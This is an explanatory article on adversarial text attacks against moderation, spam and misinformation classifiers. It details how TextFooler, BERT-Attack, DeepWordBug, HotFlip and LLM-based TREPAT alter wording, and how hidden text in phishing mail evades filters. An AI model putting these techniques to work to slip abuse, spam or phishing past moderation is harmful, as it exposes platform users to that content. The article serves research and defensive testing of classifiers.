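# Adversarial text examples against classifiers, and their use in defending moderation models

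## Text classifiers, flagged text and adversarial examples

An adversarial text example is a text altered so that a classifier changes its decision about it, although a human reader would not. A classifier is a model that scores a text for each of several categories, such as toxic and not toxic. Online platforms rely on classifiers because people post far more than moderators could read, so people who want to get an insult or a fraudulent email through have a reason to look for wording that the classifier misses. Researchers and platforms also look for such wording, both to measure how easily a moderation model fails and to train the model on it with the correct labels, which is called adversarial training.

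Spammers were disguising their messages from statistical filters in the early 2000s, before the term "adversarial example" existed. The term came from research on image recognition, and researchers applied it to toxicity detection in 2017.

### From text to decision

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. For example, "unwatchable" might become "un", "watch" and "able". Each token corresponds to a row of numbers. The model combines these rows using weights, which are numbers learned from labeled examples, to produce a score, usually between 0 and 1. The platform sets a threshold and flags any text that scores above it. It then warns the author, hides or removes the text, or sends it to review.

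Suppose a toy classifier gives each word a fixed weight, adds the weights, and converts the sum *s* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). In "Your argument is stupid", let "stupid" have a weight of 2.2, "your" 0.1, "argument" −0.3 and "is" 0. The sum is 2.0 and the score is 0.88, so a platform with a threshold of 0.8 flags the comment. Now replace "stupid" with "daft", and suppose that "daft" was rare in the training examples and has a weight of only 0.9. The sum drops to 0.7 and the score to 0.67, so the comment passes even though it is no more polite. In modern models, a word's contribution depends on the words around it, but the final score is still compared with a threshold.

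That number is often not a probability, although it looks like one. Perspective, a toxicity scorer that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that its scores correspond neither to the severity of a comment nor to the share of people who would object to it. They also note that researchers chose their thresholds study by study, often without reporting them. Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless comments but lets more abuse through.

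The classifier is one part of a longer pipeline. On Facebook and Instagram, a model predicts whether a post breaks a rule, and a separate system then determines whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to human reviewers, whose decisions become new training data (Meta, 2022). Authors can appeal. In the European Union, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal procedures in two years, and platforms overturned about 30% of them, according to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). These reversals show that platforms wrongly flag many authors, although 30% is not the error rate of moderation as a whole, because people appeal when they think they have a case.

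Moderation models in 2026 differ enormously in size. Small language models such as BERT and RoBERTa need fine-tuning, or further training, on posts that people have labelled. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes them as effective on explicit slurs but weak on sarcasm and coded language. At the other extreme, a platform can give a general-purpose large language model (LLM) its written policy and have it classify posts. Meta's Llama Guard models fall between the two. They are LLMs tuned for moderation, and an administrator can give them a new policy without retraining. Running a large model on every post is slow and expensive, so platforms tend to reserve LLMs for doubtful cases that smaller models handle badly (Kath et al., 2026).

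LLMs are also taking over part of the review stage. At Meta, they replaced roughly half of all requests for human moderation in 2025, and the company planned to exceed 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays a Financial Times report. Meta keeps people for the riskiest decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts (Meta, 2026). Employees told The Guardian that the new systems remove posts they should leave up and that users have more trouble getting mistakes corrected, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people. That average does not measure how well they handle text altered to evade them. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs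 in Content Moderation* (2026) invites public comment on questions including how to test and audit LLM moderation and when to route a case to a person.

### The definition, and why text is awkward

Write *x* for the original text and *x′* for the altered one. Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's decision and *y*(*x*) the true label, meaning the category that informed human readers would give the text. Then *x′* is an adversarial example if

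*f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*),  *y*(*x′*) = *y*(*x*),  and *x′* ∈ *C*(*x*).

The last condition is that *x′* belongs to *C*(*x*), the set of alterations that the attack permits. A researcher might allow changes to at most a tenth of the words and require that every replacement be a near-synonym and that the sentence stay grammatical. Without stated constraints, an attacker could replace the whole text with another that has the same label, and researchers could not compare attacks. The "daft" comment meets all three conditions. If the threshold is 0.8, a comment whose score drops from 0.95 to 0.85 fails the first condition, because the platform still flags it.

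The second condition is easier to meet with images than with text. An attacker can change the brightness of every pixel by an amount too small to see, so the correct label almost certainly stays the same. Words are discrete, and no word lies a thousandth of the way from "dull" to "lively", so an attacker has to swap, insert or delete whole units, and a reader can notice each change. Effective changes are also harder to find in text. An attacker can use calculus to work out which direction to nudge each pixel, but the same calculation on a sentence gives a point between words, and the attacker must then search for a real word nearby.

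A single word can also reverse the meaning of a text. Deleting "never" from "The plot is never dull" turns praise into complaint. Meta describes a case from its own work where two small word changes made a false headline about public health accurate. A system that treats near-copies alike would wrongly remove the corrected version. An edit meant to change the true label along with the classifier's decision is called a counterfactual edit. It differs from an adversarial example only in that an adversarial example is meant to keep the true label the same.

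Classifiers can miss such reversals. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) negated nine rude phrases from Perspective's demonstration website, so that "It's stupid and wrong" became "It's not stupid and wrong". The phrases scored between 79% and 91% before negation and between 65% and 84% after it. The true label changed but the scores changed little, which is the opposite of what happens in an adversarial example. Both failures occur because the score depends too heavily on particular words.

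### Access and measurement

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and its weights and can calculate which words matter most. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs, which may be full scores, as on Perspective's website, or just whether a comment appeared. The query budget is the number of times the attacker may consult the classifier for one text. A small budget matters more to a black-box attacker, who has to find the important words by trial and error.

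Three figures describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered texts. Attack success rate is the share of attempted texts for which the attack changes a correct decision, and robust accuracy is accuracy on texts altered by a stated attack. Take 100 film reviews that a classifier must sort into favourable and unfavourable, and suppose it gets 90 right. Its clean accuracy is 90%. An attack that swaps words for synonyms, with a budget of 200 queries per review, now tries those 90 and changes the decision on 36. The attack success rate is 36/90, or 40%. The classifier still gets 54 of the 100 right, so its robust accuracy against this attack is 54%. As long as the attack tries every text that the classifier had right,

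robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

These figures are correct only if the 36 altered reviews kept their true labels. If people read them and find that 9 no longer express the original opinion, only 27 are adversarial examples. The success rate then falls to 30% and robust accuracy rises to 63%, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

Robust accuracy also applies only to one attack and one version of a model. A classifier that withstands synonyms may fail badly on misspellings, and an attack allowed more queries usually finds more failures. Versions can be hard to track in hosted services. Jigsaw, for example, retrained Perspective without version numbers or change logs. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a standard collection of text prompts with a later version, around 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed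 from non-toxic to toxic.

### From spam filters to phishing mail

The statistical spam filters of the early 2000s worked much like the toy classifier. A naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind, computes

log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)],

where the sum runs over the words in the message, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Words that are commoner in legitimate mail than in spam have negative weights. A spammer can therefore leave the sales pitch alone and add innocent words until the total drops far enough.

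In 2004, Wittel and Wu studied versions of this trick, as did Graham-Cumming separately. Dalvi and colleagues analysed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the filter that same year. Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* and studied how much an attacker could learn without seeing inside the filter, which is known as the black-box setting.

The same pair measured this trick in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter (in effect, logistic regression) on messages that Hotmail users had labelled, then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words backfired, because spam already contained so many of them. The most frequent English words helped, but between 845 and 2,110 were needed. Words that are frequent in ordinary English but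 rare in spam worked much better. With the best list for each filter, an attacker needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy, without sending any test messages. An attacker who could send test messages needed only 30 words.

In that study, the maximum entropy filter did better than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, missing 31% fewer spam messages at the same rate of false alarms. But the word it most strongly associated with legitimate mail carried 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. This bears on every later claim about accuracy, because the more accurate filter depended far too much on a few words, which an attacker able to query it could find.

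Hosseini and colleagues tested adversarial text against Perspective, a moderation model, in February 2017, shortly after its launch. They had access only to the scores on the public website, not to the model or its training data. By adding small misspellings and stray punctuation to the rude words, they lowered the scores of nine phrases from 79–91% to 2–20%, although readers would still easily recognise the insults. They also noticed that an alteration that worked in one phrase tended to work in others. Nine phrases altered by hand do not give an attack success rate, but they show that simple changes could defeat a widely promoted scorer. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), a paper on negated toxic comments, briefly reports no significant improvement when its own research began, but gives no figures.

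Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

Attackers are again using innocent words on a large scale. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails since April that combine a visible offer of gift cards or reward points with harmless text hidden from the recipient, such as stories and project notes. The security firm Cisco Talos had already tracked hidden text of this kind from March 2024 to July 2025, so only the scale was new in 2026. Hidden text automatically meets the second condition of the definition, because it leaves the visible message, and therefore the true label, unchanged.

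Whether it works is less clear. Cisco Talos showed that a small hidden addition could change how GPT-4o mini, a small LLM from 2024, classified the intent of a phishing email. But a million detected emails are a million that the vendor caught. A threat researcher at Sublime Security, which found a newsletter and an entire romance novel hidden in phishing mail, told IT Brew: "We did not see it work". Microsoft (2026) observed a related campaign that broke up finance words with invisible characters and reached 2.37 million messages on its busiest day. Over 99% of those messages were flagged by → layers

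 of defence that did not depend on the text trick at all, among them sender reputation and checks on links.

### Who runs the search

Attacks that query the classifier share the same loop. They edit the text, check the new score, keep the edit if the score moved in the desired direction, and stop when the classifier's decision changes. The loop works the same way whatever the motive of the person running it, and three parties have a use for it.

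An evader starts with a text that the platform correctly flagged and wants to reword it so that it is still abusive but no longer flagged. For example, replacing "stupid" with "daft" doesn't change the text's true label.

An honest author also starts from flagged text, and may use an editing tool, software that shows why a text was flagged or suggests other wording. If the flag was right, the author can write "Your argument is mistaken" instead. This is a counterfactual edit, in which the decision changes because the true label does. But the flag may be wrong. In Jigsaw's own early tests, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. An author who rewords such a sentence until it passes changes the decision but not the true label, and may satisfy every constraint in *C*(*x*). If so, the reworded sentence is formally an adversarial example, even though the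 new decision is correct. This is why attack success rate counts only changes to decisions that were correct to begin with.

A defender runs the evader's search on the platform's model, usually with white-box access and no limit on queries. When the search finds "Your argument is daft", the defender records the comment with its true label, rude, and can use it to test or train the next version of the model.

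## Generating altered texts that change a classifier's decision

A program can run this search without a person choosing a single word. Published attack programs look very different from one another, but Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, showed that they share most of their machinery. Their free software library assembles every attack from four parts:

1. a goal, which is the test for success. Against a classifier this is usually any wrong decision, though an attacker can also aim for one particular category;
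2. a transformation, which proposes altered texts, for instance by swapping a word for a synonym or transposing two letters;
3. constraints, which throw out proposals that stray too far from the original, such as those that break the grammar or change too many words;
4. a search method, which fixes the order in which the attack tries the proposals and which of them it keeps.

One such attack replaced "Perfect" in "Perfect performance by the actor" with "Spotless". This changed a BERT classifier's rating from favourable, with 99% confidence, to unfavourable, with 100% confidence.

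TextAttack began with 16 published attacks, and its documentation now lists 24. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts attacks on words and characters by the same four parts.

The goal corresponds to the first condition in the definition of an adversarial example, that the decision changes. The transformation and the constraints together determine *C*(*x*), the set of permitted alterations. No part checks the condition that the true label stays the same. Attacks treat any text that satisfies the constraints as having kept its label, but sometimes the label has changed.

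An attack needs a search method because it cannot try every altered version of a text. A text of *W* words with *T* possible replacements for each has (*T* + 1)^*W* − 1 altered versions (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). A 20-word review with 50 possible replacements for each word has more than 10^34.

Editing a text without searching for changes that work is a weak attack. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small language model to recognise spam text messages with 98.75% accuracy. They then applied a fixed series of edits to a few spam messages, replacing letters with digits, inserting stray spaces and adding a polite closing phrase. The spam score changed a little in most of the examples they show, and no message passed as legitimate. This was a small teaching exercise, so it is little evidence that the filter is robust. It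 also didn't use the scores to choose the next edit, and the attacks below are stronger because they use that feedback.

### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that needs the classifier's scores as well as its decisions. TextFooler became the standard of comparison for later attacks.

It starts by working out which words matter. It deletes each word in turn, sends the shortened text to the classifier and notes how far the score for the correct category falls. Writing *F*(*X*) for that score, the importance of word *w* is

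*I*(*w*) = *F*(*X*) − *F*(*X* without *w*).

If deleting a word changes the classifier's decision, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new category's score to that word's importance score, which moves the word up the list of words to replace. It skips function words such as "the" because replacing them tends to make the text ungrammatical.

It then takes the most important word and looks for replacements in a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways are close together. An ordinary embedding could suggest "bad" as a replacement for "good", because people use the two words in the same places, so TextFooler uses an embedding that other researchers had adjusted for finding synonyms. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and takes the 50 nearest words with a similarity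 above 0.7.

TextFooler filters these candidates in two steps. It first keeps only words with the same part of speech as the original. It then puts each remaining candidate into the text and uses a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to turn the old and new versions into lists of numbers. If the cosine similarity of the two lists falls below a threshold, TextFooler rejects the candidate. In a review containing the words "melrose place", the attack replaced "place" with "spot" when it used this second filter and with "mise" when it didn't.

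TextFooler then queries the classifier about the remaining candidates. If any of them change the decision, it keeps the one that leaves the text most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word in the ranking. This is a greedy search, which means it takes the best step available and never undoes an earlier one.

### One phrase worked through

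Take "poorly executed comedy", a phrase from an unfavourable film review. All the scores here are invented. The classifier gives the phrase 0.91 for "unfavourable" and chooses that category whenever the score is 0.5 or higher. That is the first query. Three more queries, one for each deletion, produce the ranking:

| Text sent to the classifier | Score for "unfavourable" | Importance of the missing word |
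|---|---|---|
| executed comedy | 0.55 | poorly: 0.36 |
| poorly comedy | 0.84 | executed: 0.07 |
| poorly executed | 0.93 | comedy: −0.02 |

The attack begins with "poorly". Suppose the word has just three neighbours in the embedding: "badly", "clumsily" and "poor". "Poor" is an adjective, so the part-of-speech filter removes it before the attack queries the classifier with it. "Badly executed comedy" scores 0.88, and the classifier still labels the review unfavourable. "Clumsily executed comedy" scores 0.46, which changes the label to favourable. A reader would still take the review as a complaint, so this is an adversarial example.

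The attack used six queries: one for the original phrase, three for the deletions and two for the candidates. If "clumsily" had scored 0.58, the attack would have kept it as the best candidate so far and moved on to "executed". With 50 neighbours instead of three, the first word alone could have taken 50 queries.

Real runs need more queries because real reviews are longer. On single-sentence film reviews averaging 20 words, TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, using 166 queries per review and changing 16.7% of the words. By the formula given earlier, that is an attack success rate of 87%. On full-length reviews from the film site IMDB, averaging 215 words, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. The attack changed only 6.1% of the words but needed 1,134 queries per review. Two older kinds of neural network, one convolutional and one recurrent, were even less robust,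 with robust accuracy against TextFooler between 0% and 3.1% on the two sets of film reviews.

These 2019 results cover models that were then either new or already becoming outdated. They are still of some interest to moderators because platforms continue to fine-tune BERT and related models.

In the same paper, Jin and colleagues found that, on a collection of real and fake news articles, it was easy to make the classifier take a real article for fake but much harder to make it take a fake one for real. This matters for moderation because a single success rate averages the two directions, while someone trying to get banned content through cares only about making it pass as allowed.

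### Other sources of replacement words

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, took synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English, rather than from a word embedding. Their attack, PWWS, also replaces the name of a person, place or organisation with another of the same type that appears often in texts of the other categories. This may leave the opinion in a film review intact while changing whom the review is about.

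PWWS finds the best synonym for every word before it replaces any of them. It then ranks the words by

*H*ᵢ = softmax(*S*)ᵢ × Δ*P*ᵢ,

where *S*ᵢ is the fall in score when a marker for "unknown word" takes the place of word *i*, and Δ*P*ᵢ is the fall that the best synonym achieves. The softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1.

PWWS ranks words mostly by how much a real replacement can lower the score, whereas TextFooler ranks them by the effect of deleting them. In the film phrase, if the unknown-word marker has the same effect as deletion, the three importances of 0.36, 0.07 and −0.02 become similar weights of 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28. The best synonym for "poorly" lowered the score by 0.45. If the best one for "executed" lowers it by 0.10, multiplying each reduction by the word's weight gives 0.19 and 0.03. PWWS therefore avoids changing a word that matters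 a great deal but has no useful synonym.

PWWS changes fewer words than ranking by *S* alone. On IMDB reviews, it lowered a convolutional network's accuracy from 86.55% to 5.50% while replacing 3.81% of the words, whereas ranking by *S* alone lowered accuracy to 9.64% and replaced 14.38%. PWWS was much less effective against a similar network that classified news stories by topic, lowering its accuracy from 90.56% to 56.72%. The method's drawback is that it must query the classifier with every synonym of every word before making its first replacement.

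WordNet and the embedding offer the same synonyms for a word in every context, even where some don't fit. For "The restaurant service was poor", a word-by-word method may give "broke" as a replacement for "poor". A masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from its context, is more likely to produce "terrible". BERT is a masked language model before it is fine-tuned as a classifier, and two groups used it to generate replacements in 2020.

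*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words much as TextFooler does, but blanks out each word instead of deleting it. To find replacements, it runs BERT on the text with the original word still in place. If the last word of "I like the cat" were blanked out, "dog" would fit just as well, but with "cat" visible, BERT's suggestions stay closer to the original meaning. This also saves computing, because a single pass through BERT gives suggestions for every position in the text. BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from opposites, so for reviews the attack uses a dictionary to remove opposites.

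On IMDB reviews, BERT-Attack lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4%, using 454 queries per review and changing 4.4% of the words. The paper reports that TextFooler lowered accuracy to a similar 13.6% on the same task, but needed 1,134 queries per review and changed 6.1% of the words.

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) blanks out the word and uses BERT to fill the gap. In the paper's own example, BERT may replace "good" in "the food was good" with "bad", which is fluent but changes the true label. BAE relies on the sentence-similarity and part-of-speech filters to catch such cases. Its main novelty is that it can also insert words. For example, an attack on the film phrase might keep all three words and add another to make "poorly executed romantic comedy".

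BAE lowered accuracy more by inserting words than by replacing them. On single-sentence film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 85.28% to 44.05% with replacement alone and to 32.05% with insertion alone. It fell to 19.21% when BAE could replace a word and then insert another beside it.

### Misspellings and gradients

DeepWordBug keeps the original words but misspells some of them. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the attack ranks words by their effect on the classifier's score, then alters each of the top words by swapping two letters or by replacing, deleting or inserting one. One example turns "a special place in my heart" into "a special place in my herat". Many classifiers of the time had a fixed dictionary and treated every word outside it as the same "unknown" token, so a typo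 kept the model from recognizing a word that people could still read easily. The kind of typo made little difference. Newer models instead split unfamiliar words into pieces, and a typo produces pieces that the model has rarely seen together.

The attack doesn't compare synonyms, so it needs only about one query per word. Across eight collections of texts, its best ranking method removed on average 68% of the accuracy of a recurrent network that reads words. The best result against a convolutional network that reads characters was 48%. These reductions are less surprising given that the attack could change up to 30 letters per text. The news items in the test averaged about 41 words, so by changing one letter per word, the attack could misspell nearly three quarters of the words in an average item. The spam collection's emails were longer, and 30 words made up 16% of the text.

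Misspellings also transfer well from one model to another. When Gao and colleagues fed texts altered against one recurrent network to others trained for the same task, accuracy dropped from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. Synonyms transfer poorly; in the TextFooler experiments, the two older networks were still about 85% accurate on the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT. This is probably because a typo exploits the dictionary all these networks had in common, while a synonym exploits the particular weights one network learned. Anyone who tests a classifier with synonym attacks made for a different model may therefore overestimate its robustness.

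All the methods so far can work from scores alone. HotFlip, by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, is a white-box attack. The obstacle, as explained earlier, is that calculus on a sentence leads to a point between words. HotFlip gets round it by using calculus only to rank real letter swaps. Let *J* be the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gets more wrong. The model represents each letter as a row of zeros with a single 1, and the gradient shows how quickly *J* would rise if each entry in that row grew. The estimated effect of replacing letter *a* with letter *b* in a given position is then

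Δ*J* ≈ ∂*J*/∂*x*⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂*J*/∂*x*⁽ᵃ⁾.

HotFlip uses one forward and one backward pass through the model to estimate how much each possible character swap would change the classifier's loss. Testing every swap by query in a 200-character text, with an alphabet of 70 symbols, would take nearly 14,000 queries. The estimate is rough because gradients describe the effect of very small changes and a character swap is a large one, so HotFlip recalculates after each swap. It also uses beam search, which keeps several promising versions of the text at each step, while greedy search keeps only one.

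In one news item about Soweto, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed the classifier's label from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. By changing up to a tenth of the characters, HotFlip made a character-level classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of items.

The same idea rarely worked on whole words. The attack could replace a word only with a very close neighbour in the embedding space that had the same part of speech, and it could not replace function words. Under these rules, Ebrahimi and colleagues could make only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, from 2% of the film reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly.

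### Why headline figures do not compare

A fall from 90% success to 2% reflects the constraints as much as the attack. The same problem affects the whole literature. In its original evaluation, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on single-sentence film reviews to 11.5%. When Garg and Ramakrishnan ran it on reviews from the same collection, their BERT classifier kept 30.74% accuracy. They had trained their own classifier, and small differences in the filters can add up to a gap this large.

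Yoo and colleagues compared ten variants of the search for altered texts against the same classifiers, keeping the transformation and constraints fixed within each comparison. One set of tests used Yelp reviews, a BERT classifier and synonyms from a word embedding. Ranking words by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does, succeeded on 33.7% of reviews with 189 queries each. A beam search that kept eight versions at each step succeeded on 42.7% with 5,546 queries. Particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a population of 60 altered texts and recombines the best, succeeded on 47.2% but needed 20,279 queries, over a hundred times as many as deletion ranking.

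They then took synonyms from HowNet, a lexical database, and dropped the constraint on embedding distance. The deletion ranking now succeeded on 91.9% of reviews of the same kind, with 364 queries. Changing the permitted replacements had raised the success rate by 58 points, while changing the search method had moved it by at most 17.

Ranking words by importance mainly helps an attack succeed with few changes, which qualifies a well-known result in the TextFooler paper. There, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on film reviews when the attack picked words at random, but only 11.5% when it ranked them. In the benchmark's Yelp tests, the gap was much smaller: random order succeeded on 29.9% of reviews and deletion ranking on 33.7%. Random order also needed only a third as many queries because it skipped the ranking step. The results differ because Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words fixed,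 so a random attack used up its few changes on words that hardly mattered, while Yoo and colleagues let the attack continue through the whole text.

The TextAttack documentation advises against comparing the 24 attacks in their default form, since each has its own constraints and thresholds. A vendor's claim that a moderation model "resists TextFooler" means little unless the vendor also gives the thresholds.

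### From single words to whole passages

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2025), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, identify two weaknesses of word-replacement attacks. The first is that they can require hundreds or thousands of queries to the classifier. Researchers can run that many in a laboratory, but an outsider who submitted a thousand versions of one post to a platform would soon lose their account. The second is that replacing words one at a time often distorts the surrounding phrase.

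An attacker can use fewer queries in two ways. One is to learn from earlier attacks, and Przybyła, McGill and Saggion had built a program that does this, XARELLO, which they describe in *Know Thine Enemy*. It applies reinforcement learning to its past successes and failures against a classifier, and later needs fewer queries to produce better examples. This training may be of little use once the platform updates the model.

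The other way is to start from better proposals, which large language models can provide. An embedding offers replacements for a word without considering its context. A masked language model considers the context but still fills one slot at a time. A generative model can rewrite the whole passage. It might turn "poorly executed comedy" into "a comedy that never comes together", which no sequence of single-word swaps would produce. People already used LLMs to simplify texts or change their style, which also requires preserving the meaning. But a full rewrite changes far more than an attack needs, and every unnecessary change risks losing the meaning. An earlier attempt to use LLM rewrites directly, in a 2024 competition on misinformation classifiers, had disappointing results.

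The 2025 program, TREPAT, first splits a text into sentences, and long sentences into phrases, because small LLMs tend to leave things out when they rewrite long passages. An LLM then rephrases each fragment. TREPAT compares the old and new wording with a standard algorithm for finding the differences between two sequences, and stores each difference as a separate change. In one example from the paper, an LLM rewrites a sentence about food prices, and the comparison yields three changes: "rise of" becomes "surge in", "is resulting in" becomes "has caused", and "discontent" becomes "unease". Methods that only replace one word with another could not make the second change.

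TREPAT discards changes that only add or only delete words, and those that affect more than two thirds of a fragment or more than a third of the text. It applies the rest through a beam search that keeps the five best versions at each step. If the changes run out before the classifier's decision changes, the LLM rephrases the best version so far and the search resumes.

The researchers compared six small LLMs, with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and found little difference between them. The instruction mattered somewhat more. Asking for an informal version worked best on journalism and encyclopaedic claims, while asking for a formal one worked best on social media posts. Rewriting a text in a style unusual for its type seems more likely to change a classifier's decision than paraphrasing it neutrally.

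The main test used four English-language tasks: spotting propaganda in single sentences, checking claims against evidence, detecting rumours in Twitter threads and recognising hyperpartisan news articles. For each task, the researchers trained four classifiers: a recurrent network, BERT and two sizes of Google's Gemma language model. Each attack could send up to 50 queries per text, a limit based on estimates that social media sites allow between 10 and 100 posts a day. The table gives the share of texts for which each attack changed the BERT classifier's decision. "Whole rewrites" is a simpler version of TREPAT that submits the LLM's wording unchanged.

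| Task | Average words | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack, random word order | TREPAT | TREPAT, whole rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 34.6% | 34.6% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 30.9% | 16.8% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Rumours | 320 | 5.3% | 6.3% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 0% | 11.0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

The bottom row shows zero because BERT-Attack uses one query per word to rank the words, so on a 709-word article it runs out of its 50 queries before it replaces anything. Choosing words at random lets it start replacing them, so the ranking hurts it in this setting.

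Whole rewrites change the most decisions, but partly because they change the text more. To penalise this, the researchers multiplied the share of changed decisions by two measures of similarity to the original, one for meaning and one for spelling. A version of TREPAT had the highest combined score in 15 of the 16 pairings of task and classifier. But on propaganda sentences, whole rewrites scored below plain BERT-Attack because they kept so little of the original wording.

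TREPAT's advantage depends on the query limit. At 250 queries per text, a word-replacing method with its own beam search overtook both versions of TREPAT. The larger Gemma classifiers were not reliably harder to fool than BERT, so a platform can't count on model size for protection. Most attacks on long texts failed under this query limit, and TREPAT changed the BERT classifier's decision on fewer than one rumour thread in five.

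Przybyła and colleagues also deliberately left one feature of TREPAT unrealistic. It needs the classifier's numerical score after every query, but someone posting on a platform normally learns only whether the post went through. A platform has its own model's scores, so it can use TREPAT for testing, but an outsider can't use the program as it stands.

Another limitation is that the LLMs often replace offensive words with euphemisms, and TREPAT has to discard most of those changes. This matters more for toxicity than for misinformation, because a false claim stays false when it is worded more politely, while an insult that has been softened enough may no longer be an insult. In that case the rewrite is a counterfactual edit, and the classifier is right to let it through.

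The following table compares the methods. The query counts for TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and TREPAT are averages per text against a BERT classifier. The range for PWWS comes from the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, who tested the PWWS ranking on Yelp reviews with three sources of synonyms.

| Method | Access needed | Unit changed | Main constraints | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Scores | Word | Embedding distance, part of speech, sentence similarity | 166 queries for 20 words; 1,134 for 215 words |
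| PWWS | Scores | Word or name | WordNet synonyms; names of the same type | 259 to 1,300 queries, depending on the synonyms |
| BERT-Attack | Scores | Word | Share of words changed, sentence similarity, no opposites in reviews | 454 queries for 215 words |
| BAE | Scores | Word, replaced or inserted | Sentence similarity; part of speech for replacements | One query per word, then up to 50 for each gap it fills |
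| DeepWordBug | Scores | Character | Number of letters changed | About one query per word |
| HotFlip | Full model | Character, sometimes word | Share of characters changed; for words, also part of speech and embedding distance | One forward and one backward run per step for each version carried forward |
| TREPAT | Scores | Phrase | Size of each change | 28 to 45 queries, with a limit of 50 |

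## Checking that an altered text keeps its meaning

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives several examples of attacks that changed a text's meaning. In one, TextFooler changed a film review's "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and a BERT classifier changed its label from favourable to unfavourable. The program counted this as a success, but the new label was correct because "baffling" and "sappy" are complaints.

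Altered texts that change the original meaning inflate the attack success rate, and they do more harm when used as training data. Suppose an attack rewords "Your argument is stupid" as "Your argument is mistaken", and the classifier's rudeness score falls below the threshold. If a defender adds the new comment to the training data with the old label, "rude", the model learns to flag ordinary disagreement.

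Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler on 9,595 film reviews and got 7,382 altered reviews that fooled BERT. A stricter variant of the attack produced only 825. Training on the 7,382 slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews, while training on the 825 slightly raised it. Neither set made the model measurably harder to fool, so correct labels don't guarantee that adversarial training works.

### Four constraints

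The same paper groups researchers' requirements for an altered text into four constraints. For each constraint, the table gives a version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

| Constraint | Version that breaks it | Automatic measure | Question for human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantics: the meaning stays the same | "a winter's day" | Similarity of word and sentence embeddings | Do the changes preserve the meaning? |
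| Grammaticality: no new errors | "Shall I compares thee" | Grammar checker | Did the changes introduce errors? |
| Overlap: few characters differ | Digits and stray symbols in several words | Edit distance | None needed |
| Non-suspicion: the text looks unaltered | "Am I gonna compare thee" | A model trained to spot altered text, rarely used | Is this text real or computer-altered? |

None of the four is the true label. Researchers test meaning because a text that keeps its meaning usually keeps its label, but there are exceptions. If a classifier tells modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the label. A film review can also lose much of its meaning and still be a complaint.

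Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. It is exact, but it doesn't measure change in meaning. Changing "The plot is never dull" to "The plot is ever dull" takes one deletion and reverses the meaning. Changing "stupid" to "daft" takes six edits, but the comment is still rude. Edit distance suits misspellings, which readers can usually correct. Even for these, *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) points out that researchers who build misspelling attacks, such as DeepWordBug, generally assume without testing that the meaning survives.

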